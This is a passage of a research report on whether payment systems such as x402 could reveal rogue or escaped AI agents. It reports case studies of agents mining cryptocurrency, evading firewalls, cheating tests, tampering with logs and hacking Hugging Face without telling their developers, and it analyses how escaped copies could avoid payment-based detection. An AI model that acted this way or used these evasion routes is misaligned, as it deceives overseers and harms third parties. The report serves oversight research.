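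The rating measures whether a service has paying customers, so it would do little to identify a rogue agent. The hobbyist's abandoned agent could earn a high rating honestly if it wrote good birthday poems. A group of rogue agents might even get part of a false rating at no extra cost, because they need to buy hosting and model access anyway. If other customers use the same suppliers, those purchases would count as genuine spending in Anduin.

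An investigator could perhaps use the same payment graph in the other direction. After an incident revealed one rogue agent's wallet, the investigator could look for other wallets that paid an unusually similar set of suppliers. Ramji and colleagues did not test this, and agents built with the same popular software would probably also share suppliers.

Voluntary reviews, such as the feedback on ERC-8004, are weaker evidence. Ramji and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 4,000 ratings there and estimated that manipulating a typical agent's score costs about a quarter of a cent.

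### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a researcher runs a detector for rogue wallets on all 491,587 payers on Base. Rogue agents own 100 of those wallets, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of these figures, only the number of payers is real.

| | Wallets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | 100 | 90 |
| Not rogue | 491,487 | about 4,915 |
| Total | 491,587 | about 5,005 |

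Only 90 of the 5,005 flags (1.8%) are correct, so an investigator would have to look into about 56 wallets to find one rogue agent. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,500 innocent wallets.

Even a 1% error rate may be optimistic. Ling and colleagues asked seven people to judge whether each of 500 payers was a real customer or part of manufactured activity. The group reached no clear verdict on 62. The researchers then trained three statistical models on the other 438. Judging by its published accuracy scores, the best model wrongly flagged about 19% of the payers that people had considered real. Finding rogue agents is a different task, but a detector with the same error rate would produce some 93,000 false flags for its 90 correct ones.

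The researchers also ran the models on the 457,400 payers outside any cluster, and a majority of the models flagged 87.82% of these payers as manufactured. The researchers do not trust this result enough to include it in their main figures. The people who labelled the sample may have mistaken honest agents for fakes because the agents behaved like machines, and the models would have learned the same mistake. Anyone training a detector for rogue agents would also have few, if any, confirmed examples to learn from.

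A flag is more likely to be right if the search starts from a smaller group. An agent that supports itself has to keep buying things, so the search could be limited to repeat buyers. In the Anduin data, 136,646 buyers made a payment in the 90 days before 21 June 2026, but only 3,656 of them paid again in the next 30 days. If all 100 rogue wallets were among those 3,656, the same detector would produce about 36 false flags, and more than 70% of its flags would be right.

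That assumption is favourable, since an agent could keep buying while regularly changing wallets. Judging by the Chainalysis figures on top-ups, steady use also seems to be spreading among ordinary customers, so the smaller group will probably grow.

### How much spending would stand out?

Running a large model takes a lot more money than looking up rose prices. Take an escaped copy that rents eight AI chips continuously and pays for them through x402. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, its bill for 280 days would be:

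8 × $2 × 24 × 280 = $107,520

This would equal 57% of the $187,861 that demonstrably went from independent payers to named services on Base over the same number of days. If the assumed price were $1 an hour, the share would be 29%, and at $4 an hour the bill would exceed the whole amount.

The copy would be much less conspicuous if it rented from a company outside the Bazaar. Its $107,520 in payments would then be only 0.8% of the $12.8 million in unattributed value. It would be harder still to find by counting payments. Paying once an hour would add 6,720 payments to a record of 136.7 million, or about one in 20,000.

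But the size of each payment might reveal the copy. Eight chips would cost $16 an hour, while Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments were for ten cents or less. A search for wallets that send $16 every hour, day and night, would presumably find fairly few. The copy could avoid that search by making smaller, more frequent payments, and x402's batch settlement does something similar for ordinary cost reasons.

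The seller would be in a better position to notice. Among catalog recipients that had ever been paid, the median had earned $3.96 in total, and only 234 had taken in at least $10 through x402. A customer spending $16 an hour would be by far the largest for almost any of these sellers. A researcher could realistically contact all 234 and ask about their largest customers, though they would have no duty to answer.

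Smaller agents would be harder to spot. A released agent that spent $1 a day on access to someone else's model would pay $280 over the period, and thousands of hobby projects could have similar bills.

### Which facilitators could add to the public record?

A facilitator usually has the web address of what a wallet bought, so its records could show that a $16 payment was for AI chips. The amount of an agent's spending that one facilitator sees depends on that facilitator's market share.

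Wang and colleagues counted 119.7 million x402 transactions on Base and Solana up to 26 December 2025. Coinbase had handled 77.2 million of them, or 64%, worth $26.9 million. Live Bitcoin News reports that Dexter, a competing facilitator, overtook Coinbase in daily transactions in mid-December and was soon processing about half of each day's total. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three largest facilitators had a combined 71% of the market by mid-May 2026.

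The first two rows below come from the 280-day study and the last from the May figures.

| Payments covered | Coinbase | Dexter | PayAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 63.5% | Under 0.1% | 17.2% |
| Solana, same period | 1.7% | 67.7% | 29.5% |
| Several blockchains, mid-May 2026 | 32.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% |

An investigator would therefore ask Coinbase first about a wallet on Base, and Dexter about a wallet on Solana. If an agent used both blockchains, its payment records would be split between the two companies.

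Sellers, rather than agents, normally choose the facilitator, and most use only one. Wang and colleagues found that only 3,629 of 53,576 sellers had used more than one. Suppose an agent buys from three sellers picked at random, and Coinbase's share of sellers equals its share of payments. Coinbase would see all three purchases about a quarter of the time if its share were 63.5%, but only 3.5% of the time if it were 32.7%. Facilitators would have to compare records to see all three more often than that.

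The same data includes payments that failed on the blockchain itself, where anyone can see them. Base had about 1.9 million of these failures, 38.5% of them because the wallet did not have enough money. Like the refused payments that only facilitators see, these could point to an agent that was running out of money.

Wang and colleagues also found that all 15 facilitators they tested broke at least one security rule, so payment records do not show every service that buyers have obtained.

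Batching may leave later studies with less data. The 280-day study depended on seeing individual purchases, and The Block reports that Mastercard's pilot also allowed sellers to batch their vouchers. Ramji and colleagues count some newer kinds of x402 payment, but on most payment routes their method misses a purchase if neither the facilitator nor the seller is on a known list. An agent's purchases from small, unlisted suppliers are the most likely to be missed.

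## What have self-funding and uncontrolled agents done so far?

Only a few public cases come close to being confirmed examples of rogue agents. In some, developers gave agents a little money and left them to earn the rest. In others, agents in training or testing took resources nobody had given them.

### Automaton, an agent with its own bills

In February 2026, Conway Research released Automaton, open-source software for an agent that has to pay for the server and AI model it runs on. Conway Cloud, its companion hosting service, sells both for stablecoins. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) points out that x402, agent wallets and always-on agents already existed. Conway combined them under the rule that an agent stops when it runs out of money.

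Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own documentation, describes how an agent starts:

1. A person installs the software, names the agent, writes its first instructions and enters a wallet address for its creator.
2. The software generates a wallet for the agent and uses it to get an API key from Conway.
3. The agent registers on the Base blockchain under ERC-8004, the open registry that admits anyone who pays the fee.
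4. It then works in a loop, in which it checks its balance, decides what to do, does it and looks at the result. It can run programs, set up websites and send money.
5. It pays Conway Cloud in USDC through x402 for its server and for each use of a model.

The agent uses the strongest models when it has plenty of credit. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes up less often and drops tasks that can wait. When the credit has almost run out, it makes as few model calls as possible while it looks for any source of income. A successful agent can also rent a second server, start a copy of itself there, and give the copy written instructions and a funded wallet.

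Conway claims that all this works without a human. But its documentation also includes commands for the creator to add money and read the agent's logs, and a promise that the creator may audit everything the agent does. An Automaton whose creator uses these tools has a principal. It becomes a released agent only if the creator leaves it to run unsupervised.

The agent also depends on its host. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* argues more generally that a wallet doesn't free an agent from human control, because somebody can still shut down the server or the model. This dependence could also make Conway Cloud a very good observation point. It rents a server and sells model access to the same wallet, so it could connect the payments with what the agent was doing. The models include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which Conway presumably buys through its own accounts. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI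 would see Conway as their customer and might know nothing about the agent or its creator.

### Did any Automaton live on its own earnings?

The only published count comes from BestHub's *Automaton*, which says that more than 18,000 agents registered within days of the launch but gives no source. Even if the number is right, registration doesn't show that an agent ever ran or earned anything.

Other counts of "agents" in the cryptocurrency business can overstate how many act autonomously. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined ten projects that offer AI agents for investing, one of which had 30,000 agents, and found that the vast majority of the agents did not trade autonomously. Some suggested trades to customers instead.

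Three days after the launch, Christopher wrote that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale. No one seems to have published an audit of the agents' wallets yet.

The one detailed first-person account, Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, is unconfirmed. Tiphis writes as Fortune Cat, an Automaton that had supposedly run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, had about $7.61 left, and had started 371 child agents, none of which were still running. The post describes the child agents as short-lived workers that often failed because of network faults, timeouts or lack of credit.

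The post lists several ways for an agent to make money, such as writing articles for tips, under a heading that describes them as models that work. It doesn't report any payments received, and it ends by asking for tips. A newly generated wallet is empty, so somebody must have put in the first money, and the $7.61 may be what was left of it. A person may also have written the entire post.

The post includes a wallet address, so anyone could look up the deposits, but they couldn't tell whether a deposit came from a reader or from the agent's creator.

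### OpenLife: six agents and one sale

The best evidence on whether an agent can support itself comes from *OpenLife*, in which Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, beginning in late March 2026. They built the agents on OpenClaw and used several models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT. They also deleted a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out would count as dead.

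The starting balance was $600. The money ran out before any agent earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had compiled and put up for sale. That was the first money any of the six had earned on its own.

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and the internet. The agents were good at solving problems they were given, but much worse at finding the problems they needed to solve to keep running. Websites also blocked them with phone verification and CAPTCHAs. The researchers had to create the agents' accounts and repair failures. The agents used models from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so agents may already be better at finding problems, but they would still lack phone numbers for verification.

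Until at least mid-June, the researchers were still involved and their money kept the agents running. A popular retelling, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, instead says that a research team gave six agents $600 each and walked away, after which five died and sami supported itself. Enterprise DNA warns that its account comes from a single thread on X.

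The $5 sale would have been easy to miss for anyone watching for rogue agents, because it went through an ordinary payment platform and would have looked like someone selling an e-book. The account behind it presumably led back to the researchers, so in this case tracing it would have correctly identified who was responsible for the agent.

The six agents also designed an "Escape Pod" procedure for surviving the loss of a server. Once the group agreed that an agent's host had died, an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. Masumori and colleagues had not seen any agent try to bypass containment, but they add that this does not guarantee safety, since they controlled the agents' resources and could stop any of them.

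### What would an agent have to earn?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Work over many steps with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, spend it and expect to cover its costs | The host shuts down its server, however rich the agent is |
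| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on other servers and pass on its keys and memory | People shut down copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own methods and code as conditions change | No single administrator can |

OpenLife's agents were at level 1, since the researchers paid for them. Automaton's design aims at the higher levels, but one company can stop every copy as long as they all rent from Conway Cloud. Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

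An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, E[*R*], at least covers its costs over the same period:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Inference means running the AI model. The tools term covers outside services, the cloud term covers servers and storage, and the transactions term covers blockchain fees. Retries are the model calls and other purchases an agent wastes when something fails.

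Qu and colleagues cite two figures that allow a rough calculation. One AI company, MiniMax, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in certain configurations. And one developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the blogging agent had used that model around the clock, its week would have looked like this:

- revenue: $200
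- inference: 24 × 7 × $1 = $168
- left for tools, cloud, transactions and retries: $32

So it could have barely broken even. If it had to repeat a fifth of its model calls, the retries would cost $33.60 and put it at a loss.

The two figures come from different agents, and both come from people with something to promote. An agent that worked only part of the day would have a smaller bill, and Qu and colleagues note that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow trade, or only some of the time. The revenue figure is more doubtful because it depends on a platform that accepts 2,000 posts in a week, at about ten cents each. Fortune Cat's post gives a limit of two articles a day for the site it used. At ten cents each, those would earn 20 cents a day, while the model costs $24 a day.

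Level 3 also requires new copies to start faster than others disappear. Qu and colleagues are thinking mainly of copies that people shut down, but copies can also run out of money. If Fortune Cat's account is true, 371 copies started and none lasted.

Qu and colleagues also consider who would keep the profit. Each copy might have its own wallet, all copies might share one with the developer, or each might send the developer a cut of its surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Such payments would help an investigator, because a wallet that regularly sent its surplus to the same address would point to somebody who benefits from the agent, even if that person never looks at what the agent does.

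### Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and who holds the keys

Truth Terminal, an earlier agent, was a chatbot that managed a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, according to Qu and colleagues. They describe it as a partial example of a self-sovereign agent that makes money for its developers, but they don't say who held the wallet's keys. If a developer held them, the chatbot could only request payments, and whoever approved them would be an ordinary principal.

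Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs on a kind of protected hardware that lets an agent create and seal its own keys, so that not even the person who deployed the agent can sign in its place (Hu and Fangting, 2026, *Agent Inheritance Protocol*). Spore.fun's agents fund themselves by issuing tokens that people buy. Once the total value of an agent's tokens reaches a set level, the agent can produce two child agents, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), and the token holders vote on the children's traits.

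These agents have relied on money from the market to keep running, but their customers were mostly speculators. Qu and colleagues write that such tokens are the only source of income for most agents of this kind, so a single change in a platform's rules could ruin them. An agent is also hard to call unsupervised when hundreds of investors are watching the price of its token.

Hu and Fangting's paper is mainly speculative fiction about blockchain rules in 2035, but it starts from a real problem. A person who runs a self-funding agent may die or lose the keys, which leaves the agent without a principal though nobody decided to release it. The change doesn't show on the blockchain, because payments from the wallet continue as before.

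### ROME, a training agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME, unlike the agents described so far, took something without permission. It is a 30-billion-parameter AI model for coding tasks, developed by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, according to ZDNet Korea's *알리바바 AI에이전트, 스스로 가상자산 채굴 시도*.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by ROME's developers, describes an incident that occurred while they were training the model by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scored well. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, running computations for a blockchain in return for new coins.

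The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside hacker, but the violations recurred over several training runs with no clear pattern in time. The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone get around the firewall, and had used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks included instructions to do either.

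The agent gained computing power that its developers were already paying for, and no purchase took place. It was a stray agent in this report's terms. Mining proceeds normally go to a wallet address, so there may have been a wallet to investigate, but *Let It Flow* gives neither an address nor an amount.

There is little evidence for ZDNet Korea's suggestion that ROME may have been gathering money and computing power to do better at its training goal. The developers call the behavior a side effect of training and say the tasks didn't require it. Their account relies on their own logs, but they had good reason to look for a more ordinary explanation and did so before blaming the agent.

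### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behavior for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

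The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them were working in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them apart. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. They coordinated on an unapproved message board that they had improvised on a shared software storage system. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 700 agents worked together on the attack itself.

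Like ROME, these were stray agents. They gained access to another company's systems and a private way to communicate while trying to get a better test score. There is no mention of a purchase in the published summaries, and the agents had little to buy, since OpenAI was already providing the models and the machines.

Many of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack recognized that hacking a real company was outside their assignment, and most carried on, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

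More such cases seem likely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

### Who paid, and who took?

| Agent | Did someone set it up to support itself? | What it obtained | Payments | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune Cat (Automaton) | Yes | Server and model time | USDC to Conway Cloud, by its own account | A post in the agent's name |
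| OpenLife's six agents | Yes, with people watching | Model time, mostly on an allowance | $5 received for a book | The researchers |
| ROME | No | Chips for mining, a connection past the firewall | None reported | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the developers |
| OpenAI's test agents | No | Access to Hugging Face's systems | None reported | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

In these cases, the only agents that paid for what they used were ones that people had deliberately set up to do so, while the uncontrolled agents took what they used without paying. The cases aren't enough to conclude that rogue agents in general steal and only well-behaved ones pay.

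Nothing suggests that ROME or OpenAI's test agents had any money to spend, so paying was probably not an option for them. OpenAI's agents were also taking a hacking test, which called for breaking into things. Both cases therefore provide little evidence of what an uncontrolled agent would do with $500 and a list of sellers that accept x402.

A firewall exposed ROME, and OpenAI's agents had a victim that could complain. An uncontrolled agent that bought server time at the listed price would set off no firewall and have no victim, so it would be much less likely to appear in a table like this one. The self-funding agents are public because their developers wanted people to know about them.

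Agents sometimes send money by mistake. ZDNet Korea mentions a trading bot, built by an OpenAI employee, that sent cryptocurrency worth about $250,000 to an X user in February 2026 because of a software error. The bot received nothing in return for the payment, which is the largest in any of these cases. It had a wallet and a principal, who had every reason to notice the loss.

The uncontrolled cases come from training and testing, where developers keep detailed logs and have staff who can read them. Even there, Alibaba's team at first mistook its own agent for an outside attacker. None of the agents described here was an escaped copy, so there is no example yet of how one would get computing power or what traces it would leave in payment records.

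## Would rogue agents use these systems or go around them?

The 2026 incidents do not show whether an uncontrolled agent with money would pay through x402 or a card network. That probably depends on what it needs to buy, which payment methods the sellers accept, and whether it is trying to hide.

An agent that avoids one payment system often ends up using another. It may avoid the card networks but use x402, or avoid x402 but still pay in USDC on a public blockchain. To leave no payment record under its own name or wallet, an agent must either buy nothing or have someone else pay.

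### Reasons to go around

An agent can read most websites without signing its requests, and it can hold USDC without using x402. Suppose an escaped copy of the travel agency's booking assistant needs a server, and a small hosting company accepts USDC. The copy could send the money directly to the company's address. The public blockchain entry would show the same details as for an x402 payment, but no facilitator would have a record of what the copy had bought. The 280-day study of Base would also have missed the payment, because no facilitator submitted it.

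Bypassing x402 this way would cost the copy only the network fee, about a cent on Base. That fee wouldn't stop an agent that had a reason to leave x402 and a seller that would accept the payment.

Rogue agents can also use older payment methods. An agent that knows its principal's card number can type it into an ordinary checkout form, and the bank sees a purchase by the cardholder with no sign that an agent was involved.

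An agent could also take computing power without paying, or get a person to pay for it. That person might do it for a fee, out of sympathy, or without knowing who they were dealing with. The seller would then have a record of a real customer who passed its checks and paid the bill, but no record of the agent using the server.

In its 2024 threat model, METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents. Establishing such a population could still be too difficult for existing agents, a question METR examined in its later assessments.

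### What cryptocurrency adds

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency makes possible some kinds of AI harm that ordinary money does not. They are also concerned with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs like the escrow contract in x402's batch settlement. Their argument rests on four properties:

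- **Sovereignty:** no bank or government can normally halt a payment.
- **Immutability:** nobody can normally reverse a payment or delete a contract.
- **Pseudonymity:** the ledger shows addresses instead of names.
- **Trustless transactions:** a contract pays automatically once someone meets its conditions, so buyer and seller don't have to trust each other.

In Marino and Juels's main example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They use the example to describe three new routes to harm. The first is "autonomy", meaning that nobody can take the contract down, and it may keep collecting victims' money after the agent stops running. The second is "anonymity", meaning that investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent, or even to tell that an agent was behind it. The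 third is "automaticity", meaning that the agent can attract helpers and suppliers because a contract guarantees their payment. Some of those suppliers could be honest sellers of computing power who don't know their customer is an agent.

The pyramid scheme is hypothetical. The real cases in the paper are stronger evidence that agents lose money than that they use money to escape control. For example, an attacker tricked an agent called AIxbt into sending about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency, a loss that illustrates how hard blockchain payments are to reverse.

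Marino and Juels accept that the four properties have gaps. Exchanges and hosted-wallet companies can still check customers, a public ledger can help investigators identify someone, and the Ethereum blockchain has undone transactions at least once. They also consider the objection that people already commit these crimes with cryptocurrency. They answer that agents can work at a much larger scale than people, and may seek money as a step towards some other goal even when nobody told them to.

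This argument is a good reason to expect some rogue agents to avoid banks, but a weaker reason to expect them to avoid x402, which doesn't require payers to identify themselves. An agent with no legal identity may use x402 to avoid the card networks.

Stablecoins also lack much of the sovereignty that Marino and Juels describe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that two large issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. An agent that feared this could hold another cryptocurrency, but the survey points out that other tokens are often volatile, while stablecoins give agents a predictable unit of account. If an escaped copy held a month's rent in a token that fell by a third, it could pay for only 20 days.

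### A wallet doesn't keep the server running

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A system has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. It has "execution autonomy" if it keeps running when people try to tamper with it or shut it down. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy.

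A wallet provides neither. It lets an agent pay without a person approving each transaction, which banks and card companies can also do.

An agent can avoid a particular payment system more easily than it can avoid having a host, unless it steals computing power or runs on machines someone has bought for it. If a hosting company closed a rich agent's account, the money would help only if the agent had already arranged to run somewhere else, and the agent would then be another company's customer.

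The survey treats agents that nobody can shut down as a serious possibility. A person might deploy one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself. The survey cites experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the machine where they were running. It also cites tests by Black and colleagues in which models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside servers, such as starting a rented machine. The models could not complete the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity verification.

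OpenLife's agents ran into the same problem when websites asked for phone numbers. An agent that cannot pass an identity check has a strong reason to choose sellers that only check whether it can pay, and x402 makes such sellers easier to find. Stricter checks elsewhere could therefore push some rogue agents towards x402.

The growth of x402 could also weaken existing checks. As the survey describes, American guidance from 2013 treats companies that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters but exempts people who only use it. Regulators have therefore concentrated on conversions between ordinary money and cryptocurrency. An agent that earned USDC and spent it with sellers that accept USDC would not need to convert money in either direction. If more sellers accepted stablecoins, such an agent would leave more entries on the public ledger but deal with fewer companies required to identify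 it.

### Sellers decide how they get paid

An agent can only use payment methods that its suppliers accept. If the one available supplier of chips takes only cards, an escaped copy needs access to a card. If the supplier takes only x402 payments, the copy has to use x402 or find someone who will. So the argument that rogue agents won't go around these systems depends on how suppliers of computing power and model access take payment.

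This probably does little to attract large buyers to x402 now. Few sellers in Coinbase's catalog had earned enough through x402 on Base by June 2026 to have rented out many chips that way. It would attract large buyers much more if large cloud companies sold chips through x402 without requiring an account. It already matters more for small purchases, such as data lookups or a few minutes of access to a model.

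Convenience is a better reason to expect some rogue agents on these systems. Marino and Juels list several ready-made packages that give agents wallets, including Coinbase's AgentKit, and mention wallets that come with an agent built in. An agent could write its own payment software, but one that already has a working wallet would need a reason to replace it.

A rogue agent has a reason to go around these systems only if it expects someone to interfere. Many may see no reason to, because they are not trying to hide. The florist's agent might go past her $200 limit because it misread the limit or expected the results to please her. It would have no more reason to disguise that purchase than the one before. A released agent that sells birthday poems might not know that its owner has stopped paying attention.

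Even then, each detour has a price. Suppose an agent earns *R* a week and would pay *C* for what it needs from the cheapest sellers. If a seller that keeps fewer records charges a markup of *m* on everything, the agent can afford it only if:

*R* ≥ *C*(1 + *m*), or *m* ≤ *R*/*C* − 1

The blogging agent in the earlier calculation earned $200 a week and would have spent $168 on its model. Even with no other costs, it could afford a markup of at most 19%. An agent that earned $2,000 from the same amount of work could pay more than ten times the cheapest price. So if discreet sellers charge more, the agents that stay with ordinary sellers will tend to be those that earn little.

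Going around these systems also takes time. An agent that spends a day looking for a willing seller has to pay for a day of model use before it gets anything.

Going around these systems may also expose an agent more than an ordinary purchase would. A person who pays for a server on its behalf can cheat it, tell a friend or go to the police. A break-in can lead to an investigation, as the one at Hugging Face did. If a thief empties the agent's wallet, the agent can't ask a bank for help without drawing attention to itself.

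### Would computing power be the easy part to stop?

Researchers disagree about whether authorities could stop rogue agents from buying computing power. It may be hard to stop an agent from getting money, especially if it is willing to commit crimes. But it still has to buy computing power from businesses that own physical machines. The more copies it runs, the more it has to buy, which should make it easier to find.

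The main reply is that small purchases face few checks. Some companies already rent out machines with eight AI chips without asking for much proof of identity. Powerful chips also have many owners in many countries, so a strict rule in one country would leave sellers in others.

The two sides may be thinking of purchases of different sizes. The table assumes that each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs $2 an hour, and each model parameter takes up half a byte. A buyer who needs more than one chip rents whole eight-chip machines.

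| Size of model | Memory for the model alone | Chips rented | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 35 gigabytes | 1 | $48 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 gigabytes | 8 | $384 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 5,000 gigabytes | 64 | $3,072 |

On 64 chips, the largest model would leave almost no memory free for the work, so it would need more. Even 64 would cost about $1.1 million a year. A customer of that size would probably want a discount, and a salesperson would then want to know something about the business. A customer who rents one chip can look like a student with a project, and a seller wouldn't have time to investigate every such customer.

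Checks on large purchases could limit how big a rogue operation becomes without preventing small ones. A large buyer might split its orders among several sellers so that no single seller would see the total, but it would then have more accounts to maintain and more chances to make a mistake. Human hacker groups have survived under similar pressure, though they have rarely had computing power close to that of a large legitimate company.

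An agent can save money by moving only its instructions and memory to a new server and buying access to a model by the request, rather than running its own. This would suit a released agent with a few dollars. The company selling the access could cut it off, though, so an agent able to run its own copy of a model would be harder to shut down.

### How capable would an agent need to be?

In November 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models developed from it over the next six months, might be capable of "rogue replication". That would require an agent to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to run independently of people, and to evade attempts to shut them down. METR judged this very unlikely if progress stayed on trend.

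The judgment relied partly on the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It also listed tasks that it thought would take an expert more than 20 hours and that it expected models still to fail more often than not. One was setting up a system that runs a language model and keeps working when hardware fails. An escaped copy would need a similar system to host itself for long.

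METR also expected an agent to have more trouble when people were working against it. The agent would have to avoid law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams, and agents had made catastrophic errors in much less adversarial tasks, such as stocking a vending machine.

The six months ended in spring 2026, and METR had said it could not rule out a break in the trend. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. The assessment is useful for its account of what rogue replication requires, but it can't establish what the newest models can do.

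METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines a different danger, that AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

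Neither of METR's later assessments withdraws its 2024 conclusion about whether anything would decisively block a capable population of rogue agents. In them, METR asked how capable the agents were.

The 2026 finding weakens the case for relying on payment records. Agents in a rogue deployment on their company's own chips would be stray agents, with their models and machines already paid for. The company's internal logs might reveal them, but x402 and the card networks would have nothing to record unless the agents bought something.

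### Three kinds of agent, at two levels of ability

In the table below, a low-capability agent can pay with tools it already has but cannot reliably arrange alternatives. A high-capability agent can compare sellers, plan for interference and recover from failures. The entries are judgments based on incentives, because nobody has yet documented an escaped copy or a highly capable released agent.

| Agent | Capability | Likely payment route | Who would see it | What could reveal it |
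|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray agent | Low | Its principal's card or hosted wallet | The principal, and the bank or wallet provider | An unexpected bill, or a refused payment |
| Stray agent | High | Often none, because its principal already pays for what it uses | The principal's technical staff, and its cloud or AI company | Unexplained use of chips, or unusual network traffic |
| Released agent | Low | The wallet its owner set up, often through x402 | Sellers and usually a facilitator, with a public record of settlement | Failed payments as money runs out, or an owner who doesn't reply |
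| Released agent | High | A mixture of x402, direct transfers and accounts that people opened for it | Its host and other sellers, each with part of the picture | Long-term earning and spending, if its host can find no responsible person |
| Escaped copy | Low | Someone else's account, or small purchases from sellers that ask few questions | The account's owner, and the seller of the server or model access | A complaint from the owner, or the contents of its requests to a model |
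| Escaped copy | High | Whatever its chip supplier accepts, probably through a person or firm | The chip supplier, and the bank of whoever pays | Computing use that doesn't fit the customer's stated business, or a helper who comes forward |

Higher capability affects the stray agent differently from the other two. While an incapable stray agent may make an obvious mistake, such as buying 400 vases, a more capable one could do far more damage without buying anything, especially inside a company that gives it wide access to its systems.

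Released agents are the rogue agents most likely to use x402. They have their own money, someone usually chose their payment software for them, and the less capable ones can do little to change it. Their owners also may not want to hide them, as with the public self-funding projects. A more capable released agent could still keep using x402 if nobody had given it a reason to switch.

Escaped copies would vary the most. One that understood its position would expect its developer to try to shut it down, so it would have a stronger reason to hide than either of the others. But it would also need a host immediately, so it may have to take whatever is available. A low-capability copy that found a working x402 wallet might well use it, while a high-capability copy could wait for something better if it had somewhere to run in the meantime.

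### Why few sightings would prove little

The rogue agents caught on payment and identity systems would mostly be those that made the least effort to avoid them, so the sightings would be an unrepresentative sample of rogue agents.

Suppose there are 100 rogue agents. Twenty are careless, and each has a 50% chance of being noticed within a year. The other 80 are careful, and each has a 0.5% chance. On average, observers would notice ten careless agents and 0.4 careful ones, so they might reasonably conclude that rogue agents are careless, even though 80% are careful.

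If the number of careful agents then grew from 80 to 800, the total population would grow more than eightfold, from 100 to 820, but the expected number of sightings would rise by only about a third, from 10.4 to 14.

A year with no sightings can be just as misleading. If there are *N* rogue agents and each has an independent chance *p* of being noticed, the probability that none is noticed is (1 − *p*)^*N*.

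| Chance that somebody notices a given agent | Chance of no sightings if there are 50 agents | Agents needed to make no sightings less than 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

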